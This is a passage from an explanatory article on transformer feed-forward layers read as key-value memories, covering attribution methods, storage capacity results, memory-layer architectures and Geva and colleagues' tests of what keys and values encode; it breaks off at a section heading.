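# Feed-forward layers as key-value memories in transformers, and what attribution methods miss when they leave them out

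## How a transformer layer computes, and what an attribution claims

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and nearly all large language models now use it. It is a stack of layers with the same structure. Inside each one, an attention layer moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer then transforms each token's vector separately. Many papers call the feed-forward layer an MLP (multilayer perceptron) or FFN.

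Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but for years most research on how transformers work focused on attention. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) tried to reverse-engineer small language models. They chose models without feed-forward layers, partly because they had had "much less success in understanding" those layers, and called this a major weakness of their work. In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the feed-forward layer had also been mostly skipped by methods that explain a model by tracing how much each input token contributes to each output vector.

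According to the influential paper *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), a feed-forward layer works as a memory that matches its input against learned patterns and adds up the vectors stored with the patterns that match. We need to know what happens to a single token inside the model to understand this account and to judge how much an explanation of a prediction loses when it leaves these layers out.

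### One token's path through a layer

A model given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" might assign a high probability to "Paris" as the next token. The model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, in a learned table. The embedding's length, d, is the width of the model. The base model of Vaswani and colleagues had a width of 512, while large models have widths in the thousands.

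After embedding the tokens, the model keeps one running vector at each token position, which Elhage and colleagues named the residual stream. Every attention layer and feed-forward layer adds its output to this vector, so at any depth it is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. No layer overwrites the vector, but a later layer can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative.

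Consider the last position, the one that holds "of". Before the first attention layer, its vector depends on that token and its place in the sequence, and on nothing else in the prompt. Attention changes this. From the vector at each position, the attention layer computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying with three learned matrices. It takes the dot product of the query at "of" with the key at every position it may use, divides by the square root of the key length d_k, and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the average of the values under those weights. For all positions at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the formula is

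Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V.

A final matrix maps the result back to width d. In practice a layer runs several such computations side by side, called heads, and adds up their outputs. The base model of 2017 had eight heads, each with vectors of length 64. If one head at "of" puts most of its weight on "Eiffel" and "Tower", the vector it adds there will consist mostly of material from those two positions. (These queries, keys and values belong to attention. The keys and values of the memory view are a different set of weights, inside the feed-forward layer.)

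Models that generate text, such as GPT-2, attend only to the current position and earlier ones, because later tokens do not exist yet when the model predicts. BERT, which is trained to fill in masked words, attends to the whole sequence.

Normalization keeps the size of the vectors under control. Layer normalization, the classic form, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then scales and shifts each entry by learned amounts:

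LN(z) = ((z − mean(z)) / sd(z)) ⊙ γ + β,

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Multiply z by ten and the result stays the same, so normalization discards the overall length of the vector and keeps its direction. Many recent models use a cheaper version, RMSNorm, that skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The position of the step has also changed. The 2017 design normalized the residual stream itself after each addition, and BERT does the same. According to Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, modern models consistently normalize before each attention or feed-forward layer instead, so that only the copy that goes into the layer changes. With X for the vectors at all the positions in use and x for the one at "of", a modern layer computes

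h = x + Attn(LN(X)), then y = h + FF(LN(h)).

The second of these steps contains the feed-forward layer, FF. Its formula is short:

FF(x) = f(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂.

Here x is the vector the layer receives. The matrix W₁ maps x from width d to a larger hidden width, usually 4d (2,048 in the base model of 2017). The activation function f acts on each hidden entry separately, W₂ maps the result back to width d, and b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets, which many recent models omit. The original f was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. BERT and GPT-2 use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that can output slightly negative values.

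The function f lets different inputs switch on different subsets of a layer's hidden units, or neurons. For example, suppose d is 2 and the layer has two neurons with no offsets. The first neuron adds the two input entries, and the second subtracts the second entry from the first. The input (3, 1) gives 4 and 2, and ReLU leaves both unchanged. The input (1, 3) gives 4 and −2, and ReLU sets the −2 to 0, so the second neuron's row of W₂ adds nothing to the output. Without f, the layer would reduce to a single linear map, W₁W₂.

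The model applies this formula with the same W₁ and W₂ to the vectors at "Tower", "city" and "of", and each result depends only on the vector at that position. The feed-forward layer at "of" can therefore respond to the Eiffel Tower only through information that attention has already brought there. Kobayashi and colleagues use "feed-forward block" to mean the feed-forward layer together with the addition and normalization around it, and the distinction between layer and block matters for their measurements.

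Feed-forward layers hold two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, leaving out the embedding table and the small offset and normalization weights. In a transformer layer of width d, attention has four matrices, for queries, keys, values and output. Each is d × d across all heads, for a total of 4d² parameters. The feed-forward layer has two matrices of size d × 4d, for a total of 8d². At a width of 1,024, attention has about 4.2 million parameters and the feed-forward layer has about 8.4 million.

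Many current models use a gated variant called SwiGLU (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*), which has three matrices instead of two. Two of them each map the input to a hidden vector. The layer applies a smooth activation to one of these vectors, multiplies the two entry by entry, and uses the third matrix to map the result back to width d. The layer still processes each position separately, and its output is still a sum with one term per neuron, so most of what holds for the plain formula still applies, but each neuron's strength is now the product of two numbers.

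### From the last vector to a prediction

After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector at "of" again and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one column of length d for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so adding 5 to every logit would change nothing. If "Paris" has a logit of 12 and "London" has a logit of 10, "Paris" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable.

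Because the residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the logit is also a sum. Ferrando and colleagues split it into one term for the token's own embedding, one for each attention head in each layer, and one for each feed-forward layer. The final normalization complicates this slightly because its divisor depends on the whole vector, but the terms add up if we fix the divisor at its value for this prompt. Suppose that of the 12 points for "Paris", 1 comes from the embedding of "of", 4 from all the attention heads and 7 from the feed-forward layers. Researchers call this breakdown direct logit attribution.

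This sum is exact and takes little compute, but Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* that it ignores all of a component's effects through later layers. An early feed-forward layer at "Tower" might add information that an attention head later carries over to "of". The sum at "of" would attribute that contribution to the head and none of it to the feed-forward layer. The embedding of "Eiffel" would also get no attribution, because a token at an earlier position has no direct path to the logits at a later one.

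### What an attribution claims

An attribution is a set of scores that divides responsibility for a model's output among candidates. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of candidate: features of the input, examples in the training data, and components of the model. This section concerns the first and third. Token attribution scores the input tokens, and might give "Eiffel" a higher score than "city" for the output "Paris". Component attribution might give the feed-forward layer in layer 6 a higher score than the one in layer 20. Both can use the same techniques, such as removing a candidate or taking the gradient of the output with respect to it, but a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

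In component attribution, feed-forward layers are among the candidates to be scored, so leaving them out creates a visible gap in the list. In token attribution, they are part of the route from the tokens to the output, and a method that skips them still gives every token a score, so the omission doesn't show in the results. Many such methods work from an attention map, a table whose entry in row i and column j measures how strongly the token at position j feeds the output at position i. The simplest version fills the table with raw attention weights, and attention rollout combines the tables of successive layers into one.

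What would make the scores right? One demand is arithmetic. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution relative to a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a row of zero vectors in place of the embeddings. An attribution has the property of completeness if its scores add up to the difference between the output on the real input x and the output on the baseline x′:

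a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′).

If the logit for "Paris" is 12 on the full prompt and 2 on the baseline, the token scores of a complete attribution sum to 10.

Plain gradients can fail to account for the full change in a function's output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though moving it from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and the resulting attributions always sum to the change in output.

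Completeness gives the size and sign of a score a meaning, but it does not determine how to divide the credit among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the minimum of two numbers. If the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives the whole point to the first number, which is the smaller one and so sets the minimum. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the possible orders of switching the inputs on, gives half a point to each. Both methods are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one of them is "somewhat subjective". There are proofs that integrated gradients is the only method with certain properties, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) observes that each of them fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

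An explanation must also match what the model does, a property called faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlighting would help users make better decisions by showing them when to trust the model, but every highlight would misrepresent how the model reached its answer. They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation simpler than the model will be wrong somewhere.

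The usual way to test an attribution is to mask tokens. If the attribution ranks "Eiffel" above "city", then masking "Eiffel" should lower the probability of "Paris" more than masking "city" does. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses two common metrics. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score when the top-ranked tokens are removed, and sufficiency measures how close the score stays to its original value when only those tokens are kept. Jantsch and colleagues measure much the same two things by replacing embeddings with zero vectors.

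A prompt with masked tokens may be unlike anything the model met in training, and the prediction may collapse for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could find no empirical test that distinguished a bad attribution from a misbehaving model or an artifact of the masking. The definition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires that the scores predict the effects of interventions and that training has prepared the model for those interventions. Most models that researchers want to explain do not meet the second condition. Masking scores are therefore more useful for ranking methods on the same model, under the same masking, than for measuring how true any one explanation is. Even a ranking can favor a method that picks the tokens whose removal does the most damage to the sentence.

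Masking a token is a special case of ablation, which removes or fixes part of a model's computation to see how the output changes. One could set the output of the feed-forward layer in layer 6 to zero at every position and check whether the model still answers "Paris". Zeroing is crude because later layers may never have received a residual stream without that contribution. Mean ablation instead substitutes the layer's average output over many prompts. Resample ablation, a form of activation patching, substitutes the layer's output from one other prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in the city of". If the answer then moves toward "Rome", the layer was carrying information specific to the landmark.

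Unlike direct logit attribution, an ablation captures effects that run through later layers, because the model recomputes those layers after the change. Testing each part takes another run of the model, and the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied has 65,536 feed-forward neurons. Recomputation also allows self-repair, in which later components compensate for the removed part. Ferrando and colleagues describe cases of this, and it means that removing a layer can leave a prediction almost unchanged even when that layer matters to it.

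## Writing a feed-forward layer as a key-value memory

The memory view begins with a change of notation. Take the feed-forward formula without its offsets, FF(x) = f(xW₁)W₂, and follow one hidden unit through it. Multiplying x by W₁ takes the dot product of x with every column of W₁. Call column i the key kᵢ. The activation function f turns the dot product x·kᵢ into a single number, the memory coefficient. Multiplying by W₂ then scales each row of W₂ by its coefficient and adds up the rows. Call row i the value vᵢ. The whole layer is

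FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x·kᵢ) vᵢ,

with one term per neuron. The rewriting is exact. Putting the offsets back changes little: b₁ shifts the point at which each neuron switches on, and b₂ adds the same vector to every output.

Geva and colleagues set this formula beside a neural memory, a component from earlier research on networks with a trainable store. A neural memory compares its input with every key in a list and returns an average of the values, weighted by how well each key matched:

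MN(x) = Σᵢ softmax(x·k)ᵢ vᵢ.

Only the function that turns matches into coefficients is different. An attention head also has this form, but its keys and values are computed from the tokens of the current prompt, so they change with every prompt, and there is one key-value pair for each position the head can attend to. The keys and values of a feed-forward layer are weights, so they stay fixed after training, and the number of pairs equals the layer's hidden width.

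The other difference from attention is normalization. Softmax coefficients are positive and sum to one, while a feed-forward layer computes each coefficient without regard to the others. Suppose a layer of width 2 has three neurons, with keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and values (0, 1), (3, 0) and (5, 5). The input (2, 1) has dot products 2, 1 and −2 with the keys. ReLU turns these into coefficients 2, 1 and 0, so the output is 2·(0, 1) + 1·(3, 0) = (3, 2). Softmax turns the same dot products into weights of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, and the output is about (0.86, 0.79). Two more inputs show how far apart the rules can be:

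| Input | ReLU coefficients | ReLU output | Softmax weights | Softmax output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2, 1, 0 | (3, 2) | 0.72, 0.27, 0.01 | (0.86, 0.79) |
| (4, 2) | 4, 2, 0 | (6, 4) | 0.88, 0.12, 0.00 | (0.36, 0.88) |
| (0, −1) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0.42, 0.16, 0.42 | (2.58, 2.53) |

Doubling the input doubles the ReLU output, but under softmax it moves weight from the second value to the first. In a real model, the normalization before the layer removes most differences in the length of input vectors, so this case matters less than the last row. There, no key matches (0, −1), so the ReLU layer adds nothing to the residual stream, but a softmax memory still returns an average of its values. Softmax also makes the keys compete, whereas ReLU allows several of them to contribute strongly at once, as *One Wide Feedforward is All You Need* (2023) notes.

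### Attention over parameters

Vaswani and colleagues made this comparison when they introduced the transformer. In an appendix titled "Two Feed-Forward Layers = Attention over Parameters", they noted that the two matrices act as keys and values, with ReLU in place of softmax. They also replaced every feed-forward layer in their base translation model with an attention layer whose keys and values were trainable weights, keeping the number of parameters the same. A version with 8 heads and 1,536 key-value pairs per head scored 25.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 25.8 for the original. Another, with 16 heads and 512 pairs per head, scored 25.9. Training took 16 hours instead of 12.

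In *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (2019), Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues removed the separate feed-forward layer. They gave each attention head extra key and value vectors, called persistent vectors because they do not depend on the prompt. The head appends these to the keys and values it computes from the tokens and takes one softmax over the combined list, so a position can attend to both earlier tokens and persistent vectors. If there are as many persistent vectors as the feed-forward layer had hidden units, the parameter count doesn't change.

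The merged layer worked about as well as the standard pair. On enwik8, a test of predicting Wikipedia text character by character, a merged model with 39 million parameters needed 1.01 bits per character, and a standard transformer of the same size needed 1.02. A merged model with 114 million parameters matched a standard one with 209 million, both at 0.98. The gain looked larger on WikiText-103, a word-level test scored by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. The merged model reached 20.6, against 24.0 for the best earlier model of similar size. But the merged model also had heads that learn how far back to look, which the earlier model lacked, so the gain can't all be attributed to the persistent vectors.

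When Sukhbaatar and colleagues removed the persistent vectors, leaving a transformer with no feed-forward layers, the model performed poorly. A model that kept a separate feed-forward layer but replaced its ReLU with softmax did worse than the merged design. So the two activation functions are not interchangeable in every architecture, even though the formulas are similar. Geva and colleagues added that replacing feed-forward layers with persistent vectors works in practice but tells us little about what the feed-forward layers of an ordinary transformer do.

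### Gated neurons

In the gated SwiGLU layer, each neuron has two sets of input weights. Write gᵢ for the gate weights and kᵢ for the other set. The layer computes

FF(x) = Σᵢ SiLU(x·gᵢ) (x·kᵢ) vᵢ, where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The coefficient is the product of two matches. *MemoryLLM* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) calls kᵢ the key and describes the gate as a learned reweighting that amplifies or suppresses it. Calling kᵢ the key is partly a convention. A strongly negative gate match switches the neuron nearly off whatever the other match is, so gᵢ is more like a ReLU neuron's key than kᵢ is.

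The main effect of the product is that a coefficient can be strongly negative. A ReLU coefficient is never negative, and a GELU coefficient goes no lower than about −0.17. In a gated layer, a gate match of 2 gives a factor of about 1.76, so the coefficient is about 5.3 if x·kᵢ is 3 and about −5.3 if x·kᵢ is −3. In the second case the layer subtracts the value. If the value, read through the unembedding, would raise the logit of "Paris", subtracting it lowers that logit. A list of the tokens that a value favors therefore doesn't fully describe a gated neuron, which may promote those tokens on one input and suppress them on another.

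### How many associations fit

The simplest way to store facts in such a layer is to give each association its own neuron. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, construct such a layer by hand, with one neuron per vocabulary token. The key is the token's embedding. The value is a sum of the unembedding vectors of all possible next tokens, each multiplied by the log-probability of its token following the key token. If the embeddings are nearly orthogonal, an input containing the embedding of "neural" activates one neuron, whose value adds the corresponding log-probability to each logit. Because log-probabilities are never positive, this layer uses its stored knowledge only to suppress unlikely continuations.

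Storing facts in dedicated neurons takes many neurons, though. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a layer that stores facts as triplets of subject, relation and answer, and recovers any one of the three from the other two. It uses three neurons for every possible pair of subject and answer, so 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers require three million neurons.

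A layer can hold far more if the associations share weights. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, prove this first for a single matrix. Give every input x a random vector e(x) of length one in d dimensions, and give every answer y a random vector a(y) of the same kind. Multiply each answer vector by the transpose of its input vector and add up the resulting matrices:

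W = Σₓ a(y(x)) e(x)ᵀ,

where y(x) is the answer that belongs to x. Multiplying W by e(x) gives the correct answer vector plus a stray term from every other stored pair. The memory's reply is the answer whose vector has the largest dot product with the result.

The stray terms don't overwhelm the right answer because they are small and partly cancel. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions have a dot product of around 1/√d. Each stray term adds the product of two such numbers, or about 1/d, to a wrong answer's score, with a random sign. With N stored pairs, these terms add up to about √N/d, while the right answer scores about 1, so retrieval works as long as N is well below d². With d = 1,000, the limit is on the order of a million associations before logarithmic factors, compared with 1,000 for strictly orthogonal one-hot vectors. The proof assumes that no two inputs share an answer.

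For a feed-forward layer with m neurons, the corresponding limit is about m·d associations, again up to logarithmic factors. The construction uses random keys. The value of each neuron is a mixture of the answer vectors of all N associations, each weighted by a function of how well the neuron's key matches that association's input. Summed over many neurons, the output is approximately

FF(e(x)) ≈ Σₓ′ (e(x)·e(x′))ᵖ a(y(x′)),

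where the power p can be made larger in a wider layer. The correct pair keeps its weight of 1, while raising the small overlaps to a power makes them smaller still.

This result fits poorly with the picture of one association per neuron that the words "key" and "value" suggest. The model that Geva and colleagues studied has a width d of 1,024 and m = 4,096 neurons per layer. One association per neuron would give each layer 4,096 associations, while the product m·d is about 4.2 million. A layer that stores anywhere near that many cannot reserve a neuron for each. In the construction of Nichani and colleagues, every value contains a little of every answer, so the layer as a whole is a memory but its individual neurons have no particular meaning.

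The proved guarantee is loose at practical sizes. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) gives the condition behind the single-matrix result as d² ≫ n(log n)⁴, where n is the number of associations. For a million associations, (log n)⁴ is about 36,000 with natural logarithms, so d would have to be well above 190,000. Trained memories do much better. Nichani and colleagues trained small memories by gradient descent and measured the most associations each could recall with 99% accuracy. The number of parameters needed grew in proportion to n log n.

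Later work has built layers by hand that come closer to trained ones in parameter efficiency. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) defines fact-storage cost as the smallest number of parameters needed to represent all possible sets of facts of a given size. Its experiments only approximate this number, by searching for the smallest layer that stores randomly chosen one-to-one maps. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) proves that a transformer block can store F facts with a number of parameters proportional to F log F, provided the attention layer delivers a clean enough input. Its hand-built layers need at most three times as many parameters as trained ones to store the same number of facts. Layers built with the neural tangent kernel, which Nichani and colleagues also use in their proof, need 15 to 63 times as many parameters as these hand-built layers.

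Attention matrices can also store facts. Nichani and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that has to find a subject and a relation among noise tokens and produce the matching answer. They proved that either the attention matrices or the feed-forward layer can hold all the associations, if large enough. In an experiment with 32 subjects and 32 relations, they could shift parameters between the two and keep accuracy near 100%, as long as attention kept enough to pick out the relevant tokens. As *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) points out, the theorems treat embeddings as random and fixed, whereas a real model learns its embeddings, which can themselves carry information about a token. Nichani and colleagues leave open how far large language models use anything like these constructions.

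### Layers built as memories

Some designers have based new layers on the key-value reading. If a feed-forward layer is a memory, one could give it far more entries and look up only the few that match. The difficulty is that finding the best of a million keys seems to require a million comparisons.

Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019), in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, avoid most of that work by building each key from two halves, one from each of two short lists. Two lists of 512 half-keys give 512², or 262,144, full keys, each with its own value. The layer turns its input into a query, splits the query in two, and finds the 32 best matches for each half. A full key's score is the sum of its two half-scores, so the 32 best full keys must be among the 32 × 32 combinations of these matches. (If 32 other first halves score higher than a given one, pairing them with the same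 second half produces 32 better keys.) The search is exact, but it compares half-queries with only 1,024 half-keys before ranking the 1,024 combinations. A softmax over the scores of the 32 best keys gives the weights for their values. The layer runs this lookup with four heads.

Lample and colleagues replaced one feed-forward layer with such a memory and trained on 28 billion words of news. A 12-layer model of width 1,024 with a memory reached a perplexity of 15.6 and ran about twice as fast as a 24-layer model without one, which reached 16.0.

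At Meta, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, extended the idea to 128 billion memory parameters. Their main design replaces three feed-forward layers with lookups into one shared memory. They started from a model with 1.3 billion parameters and scored it on two tests of factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and on PIQA, a test of physical common sense:

| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PIQA |
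|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.8 | 32.6 | 72.7 |
| 1 million values | 13.7 | 42.9 | 75.4 |
| 64 million values | 20.8 | 62.1 | 77.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, no memory | 25.1 | 64.0 | 78.4 |

Scores on factual tasks rose most. The number of parameters alone cannot explain this, because a mixture-of-experts model with slightly more parameters than the smaller memory model scored only 8.1 on Natural Questions. Mixture-of-experts models add parameters by giving each layer several alternative feed-forward networks. *UltraMemV2* (2025) develops the memory approach further in models of up to 120 billion parameters, with a different way of scoring keys.

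These results show that explicit lookup is a good way to store facts, but they also give a reason to doubt that lookup is all an ordinary feed-forward layer does. Because the layers share one memory, Berges and colleagues could replace more feed-forward layers with lookups without adding memory parameters. The model performed better with three layers replaced than with one, but with six it performed only about as well as with one. They concluded that sparse lookups and dense feed-forward layers are probably complementary.

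In *MemoryLLM*, Jaiswal and colleagues argue that the query to the memory is hard to interpret in an ordinary transformer because it mixes the token's embedding with everything that attention and earlier layers have added. They therefore trained models from scratch in which every feed-forward layer receives only the current token's embedding. "Bank" retrieves the same vectors whether the prompt is about rivers or money, so only attention can distinguish the two meanings. After training, one can compute each layer's output for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary and store them in a table. For the 1-billion-parameter model, this table would hold about 6.3 billion numbers, roughly eight times as many as the feed-forward weights it replaces, but it can be kept in slower storage outside the processor's memory.

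With this restriction, MemoryLLM had a perplexity of 22.1 on web text, while a standard transformer with the same training and the same total of about 737 million parameters had 19.7. MemoryLLM compares better when only active parameters are counted. Once its tables are in storage, 245 million of its parameters remain active, and a standard model with 265 million scored worse, at 23.2. But the comparison at equal total size is the informative one for understanding what feed-forward layers do, because it shows that a context-free memory performs worse than the same number of parameters with the full residual stream as input. A variant that returns three eighths of the feed-forward parameters to processing the residual stream came close to the standard transformer.

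Jaiswal and colleagues also scaled down the feed-forward outputs of a trained MemoryLLM to see which abilities depended on them. At half strength, accuracy fell by 70% on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and by 39% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. It fell by 3% on PIQA, 4% on Winogrande and 1% on BoolQ, which they class as reasoning tests. They conclude that these layers matter more for recall than for reasoning. The evidence about reasoning is thin, because two of these three scores had little room to fall. The full model scored 52% on Winogrande, where guessing gives 50%, and 62% on BoolQ, about what a model gets by always answering yes. LAMBADA is also an odd example of recall, since its creators chose passages whose last word people can guess only from the wider context.

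### What the algebra permits

The derivation at the start of this section used no fact about language or training. Any network with two weight matrices and an activation function between them has the form Σᵢ f(x·kᵢ) vᵢ, including an untrained one with random weights. A network of this form can also compute the absolute value of a single number x, using two neurons with keys 1 and −1 that both have the value 1. The output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. The network calculates this for any x without consulting a list of absolute values, even though its two neurons could be described as memories, one for positive numbers and one for negative numbers.

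The word "memory" fits other parts of a transformer just as well. In *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) revisit a result from the 1960s about layers that multiply their input by a single matrix. At each training step, gradient descent changes the matrix by adding the product of an error signal and the layer's input at that step. After T steps, the layer's output on a new input x is

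Wx = W₀x + Σₜ (xₜ·x) eₜ,

where W₀ is the matrix before training, xₜ is the input at step t and eₜ is the error signal, scaled by the learning rate. This too is a key-value memory. Its keys are all the inputs the layer received in training, and its values are the corrections that followed. The formula applies to the matrices that compute attention's queries and keys, and separately to W₁ and W₂. The same feed-forward layer thus has at least two exact descriptions as a memory, one with a few thousand entries and one with an entry for every training input. Irie and colleagues remark that such decompositions are not unique.

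The activation function f narrows the choice of keys and values. Without it, we could rotate all the keys together, apply the matching rotation to the values, and get the same output from different vectors. ReLU acts on each hidden entry separately, so such a rotation would generally change what the layer computes. This is some reason to treat neurons as natural units of description. But their scale is still arbitrary. If we multiply a key by 10 and divide its value by 10, a ReLU layer without offsets computes the same function. A large memory coefficient therefore doesn't show that a neuron contributes much, because the contribution depends equally on the length of its value.

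The formula also means that the layer's output is always a combination of the same fixed vectors, and the input can affect only the coefficients. Researchers can therefore list every vector that a layer can add and record when it adds each one. Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key captures a pattern in the text so far, and that its value represents the distribution of tokens that tend to come next. This has to be tested empirically, because random weights would also satisfy the formula but would not fit the conjecture.

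## What keys respond to and values predict in trained models

Geva and colleagues tested their conjecture on one 16-layer language model with 247 million parameters, trained on WikiText-103, a collection of more than 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. The model uses ReLU, so a neuron never subtracts its value. They tested the claim about keys by looking at the texts that activate a neuron. To test the claim about values, they needed a way to interpret the vector that the neuron adds.

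### The texts that activate a key

A key in this model is a list of 1,024 numbers, and you can't tell what the key matches by reading them. Geva and colleagues therefore ran the model on every beginning of every sentence in the training data ("I", "I love", "I love dogs") and computed the memory coefficient for each of these prefixes. They did this for 160 keys, ten chosen at random from each layer. For each key, one graduate student in natural language processing read the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients, described any patterns that occurred in at least three of them, and classed each pattern as shallow (a recurring word or phrase) or semantic (a recurring topic).

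The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes contained at least one of the patterns. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9. For example, one key in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes". Semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16, where one key responded to text that breaks off inside a time range ("between 3 pm and 7") and another to text about television shows. Some keys combined the two kinds, such as one in layer 6 that responded to military passages ending in "base" or "bases".

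A second test compared the layers without relying on human judgment. Geva and colleagues took 1,600 keys and the 50 prefixes that most strongly activated each one, deleted one token from each prefix, and measured how much the key's coefficient changed. Deleting the last token changed the coefficient more than deleting the first, but deleting the last token had less effect in the upper layers. This supports the claim that upper-layer keys depend less on the final word. It doesn't confirm the topics that the students named, since that would require changing a prefix's topic while keeping its final words.

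The paper includes one complete annotation, for a key in layer 5. Of its 25 prefixes, 21 end in the word "press", which the annotator listed as a shallow pattern. The word has several meanings in these texts, where players press buttons, officials talk to the press, and a wrestler performs a "Gorilla press". The annotator also listed a semantic pattern, "Press/news related", and marked it in four prefixes, including "Groening told the press". They didn't mark it in a prefix where staff members "told gaming press" something, although "press" has the same meaning there. Each key had only one annotator, so we don't know how common such inconsistencies are or how far the average of 3.6 patterns per key depends on who did the labeling.

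The annotation also had no control. Every direction in the model's vector space has 25 prefixes that score highest on it, and these will often resemble each other because the model gives similar texts similar vectors. The three-prefix rule guards against coincidences among randomly drawn sentences, but not against similarities that arise from choosing prefixes by their score on the same direction. The experiment therefore shows that people can recognize patterns in what activates a key, but not that keys pick out patterns better than other directions would.

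The 25 prefixes that activate a neuron most strongly are also a tiny fraction of all the prefixes that activate it. Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activates 10% to 50% of the neurons in a layer, so the average neuron is active on at least a tenth of all inputs, or about ten million prefixes in a training set of this size. The strongest 25 may have little in common with the rest.

Jaiswal and colleagues object that mapping a middle layer's key back to input tokens is neither straightforward nor optimal, because earlier layers have already processed the key's input. For example, a key in layer 16 that responds to television shows may only have to match a direction that earlier layers use to represent television. In that case, recognizing the pattern depends on the earlier layers as much as on the key.

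### Values as next-word predictions

Geva and colleagues interpreted each value by converting it into token probabilities with the unembedding and a softmax, as if it were the model's final vector. The probabilities aren't calibrated, because the model multiplies the value by its memory coefficient before adding it, but a positive coefficient doesn't change the ranking of the tokens. If the conjecture is right, the top token should often be the word that comes next in the texts that activate the corresponding key.

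For each neuron, "Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" compared the value's top token with the word that followed the prefix that activated the key most strongly. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate rose quickly, reaching 3.5%. A word picked at random from the vocabulary of about 268,000 would match 0.0004% of the time.

That baseline is too easy to beat, because some words are far more common than others. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that the ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of English Wikipedia, so always guessing the most frequent one would be right more than 2% of the time. Comparing each key with the value of a different neuron in the same layer would have been a stricter test.

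Individual neurons provide better evidence of a link. Geva and colleagues took the 100 values that gave the highest probability to their top token and checked them against the 50 strongest prefixes of their keys. These are some of the values for which they found a match:

| Layer | Value's top token | Share of the 50 prefixes followed by it | A matching prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | part | 92% | "…owing in large" |
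| 16 | line | 84% | "…with one ship of the" |
| 15 | each | 68% | "But when bees and wasps resemble" |
| 16 | played | 16% | "…supportive girlfriend of a depressed man (" |
| 12 | jail | 4% | "…sentenced to twenty days in" |

Word frequency can't explain why "part" follows 46 of one key's 50 strongest prefixes. But only 46 of the 100 values had even one matching prefix, although those 100 had the most concentrated predictions in the model and 97 of them came from layers 11 to 16. An exact match is a strict test, since a value might rank the right word third. Geva and colleagues also found that the next word ranks higher in the value's list in upper layers than in lower ones. This trend supports the conjecture, but by exact match it holds for only a small share of neurons, even near the top of the model.

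There are two possible reasons for the failure in the lower layers. Their values may not be predictions of the next word at all, or these layers may represent tokens differently from the final layer, so that the unembedding decodes them incorrectly. Geva and colleagues acknowledged that they had "naïvely" assumed that all layers share one space, and left the question open.

### Whether one vocabulary space fits every layer

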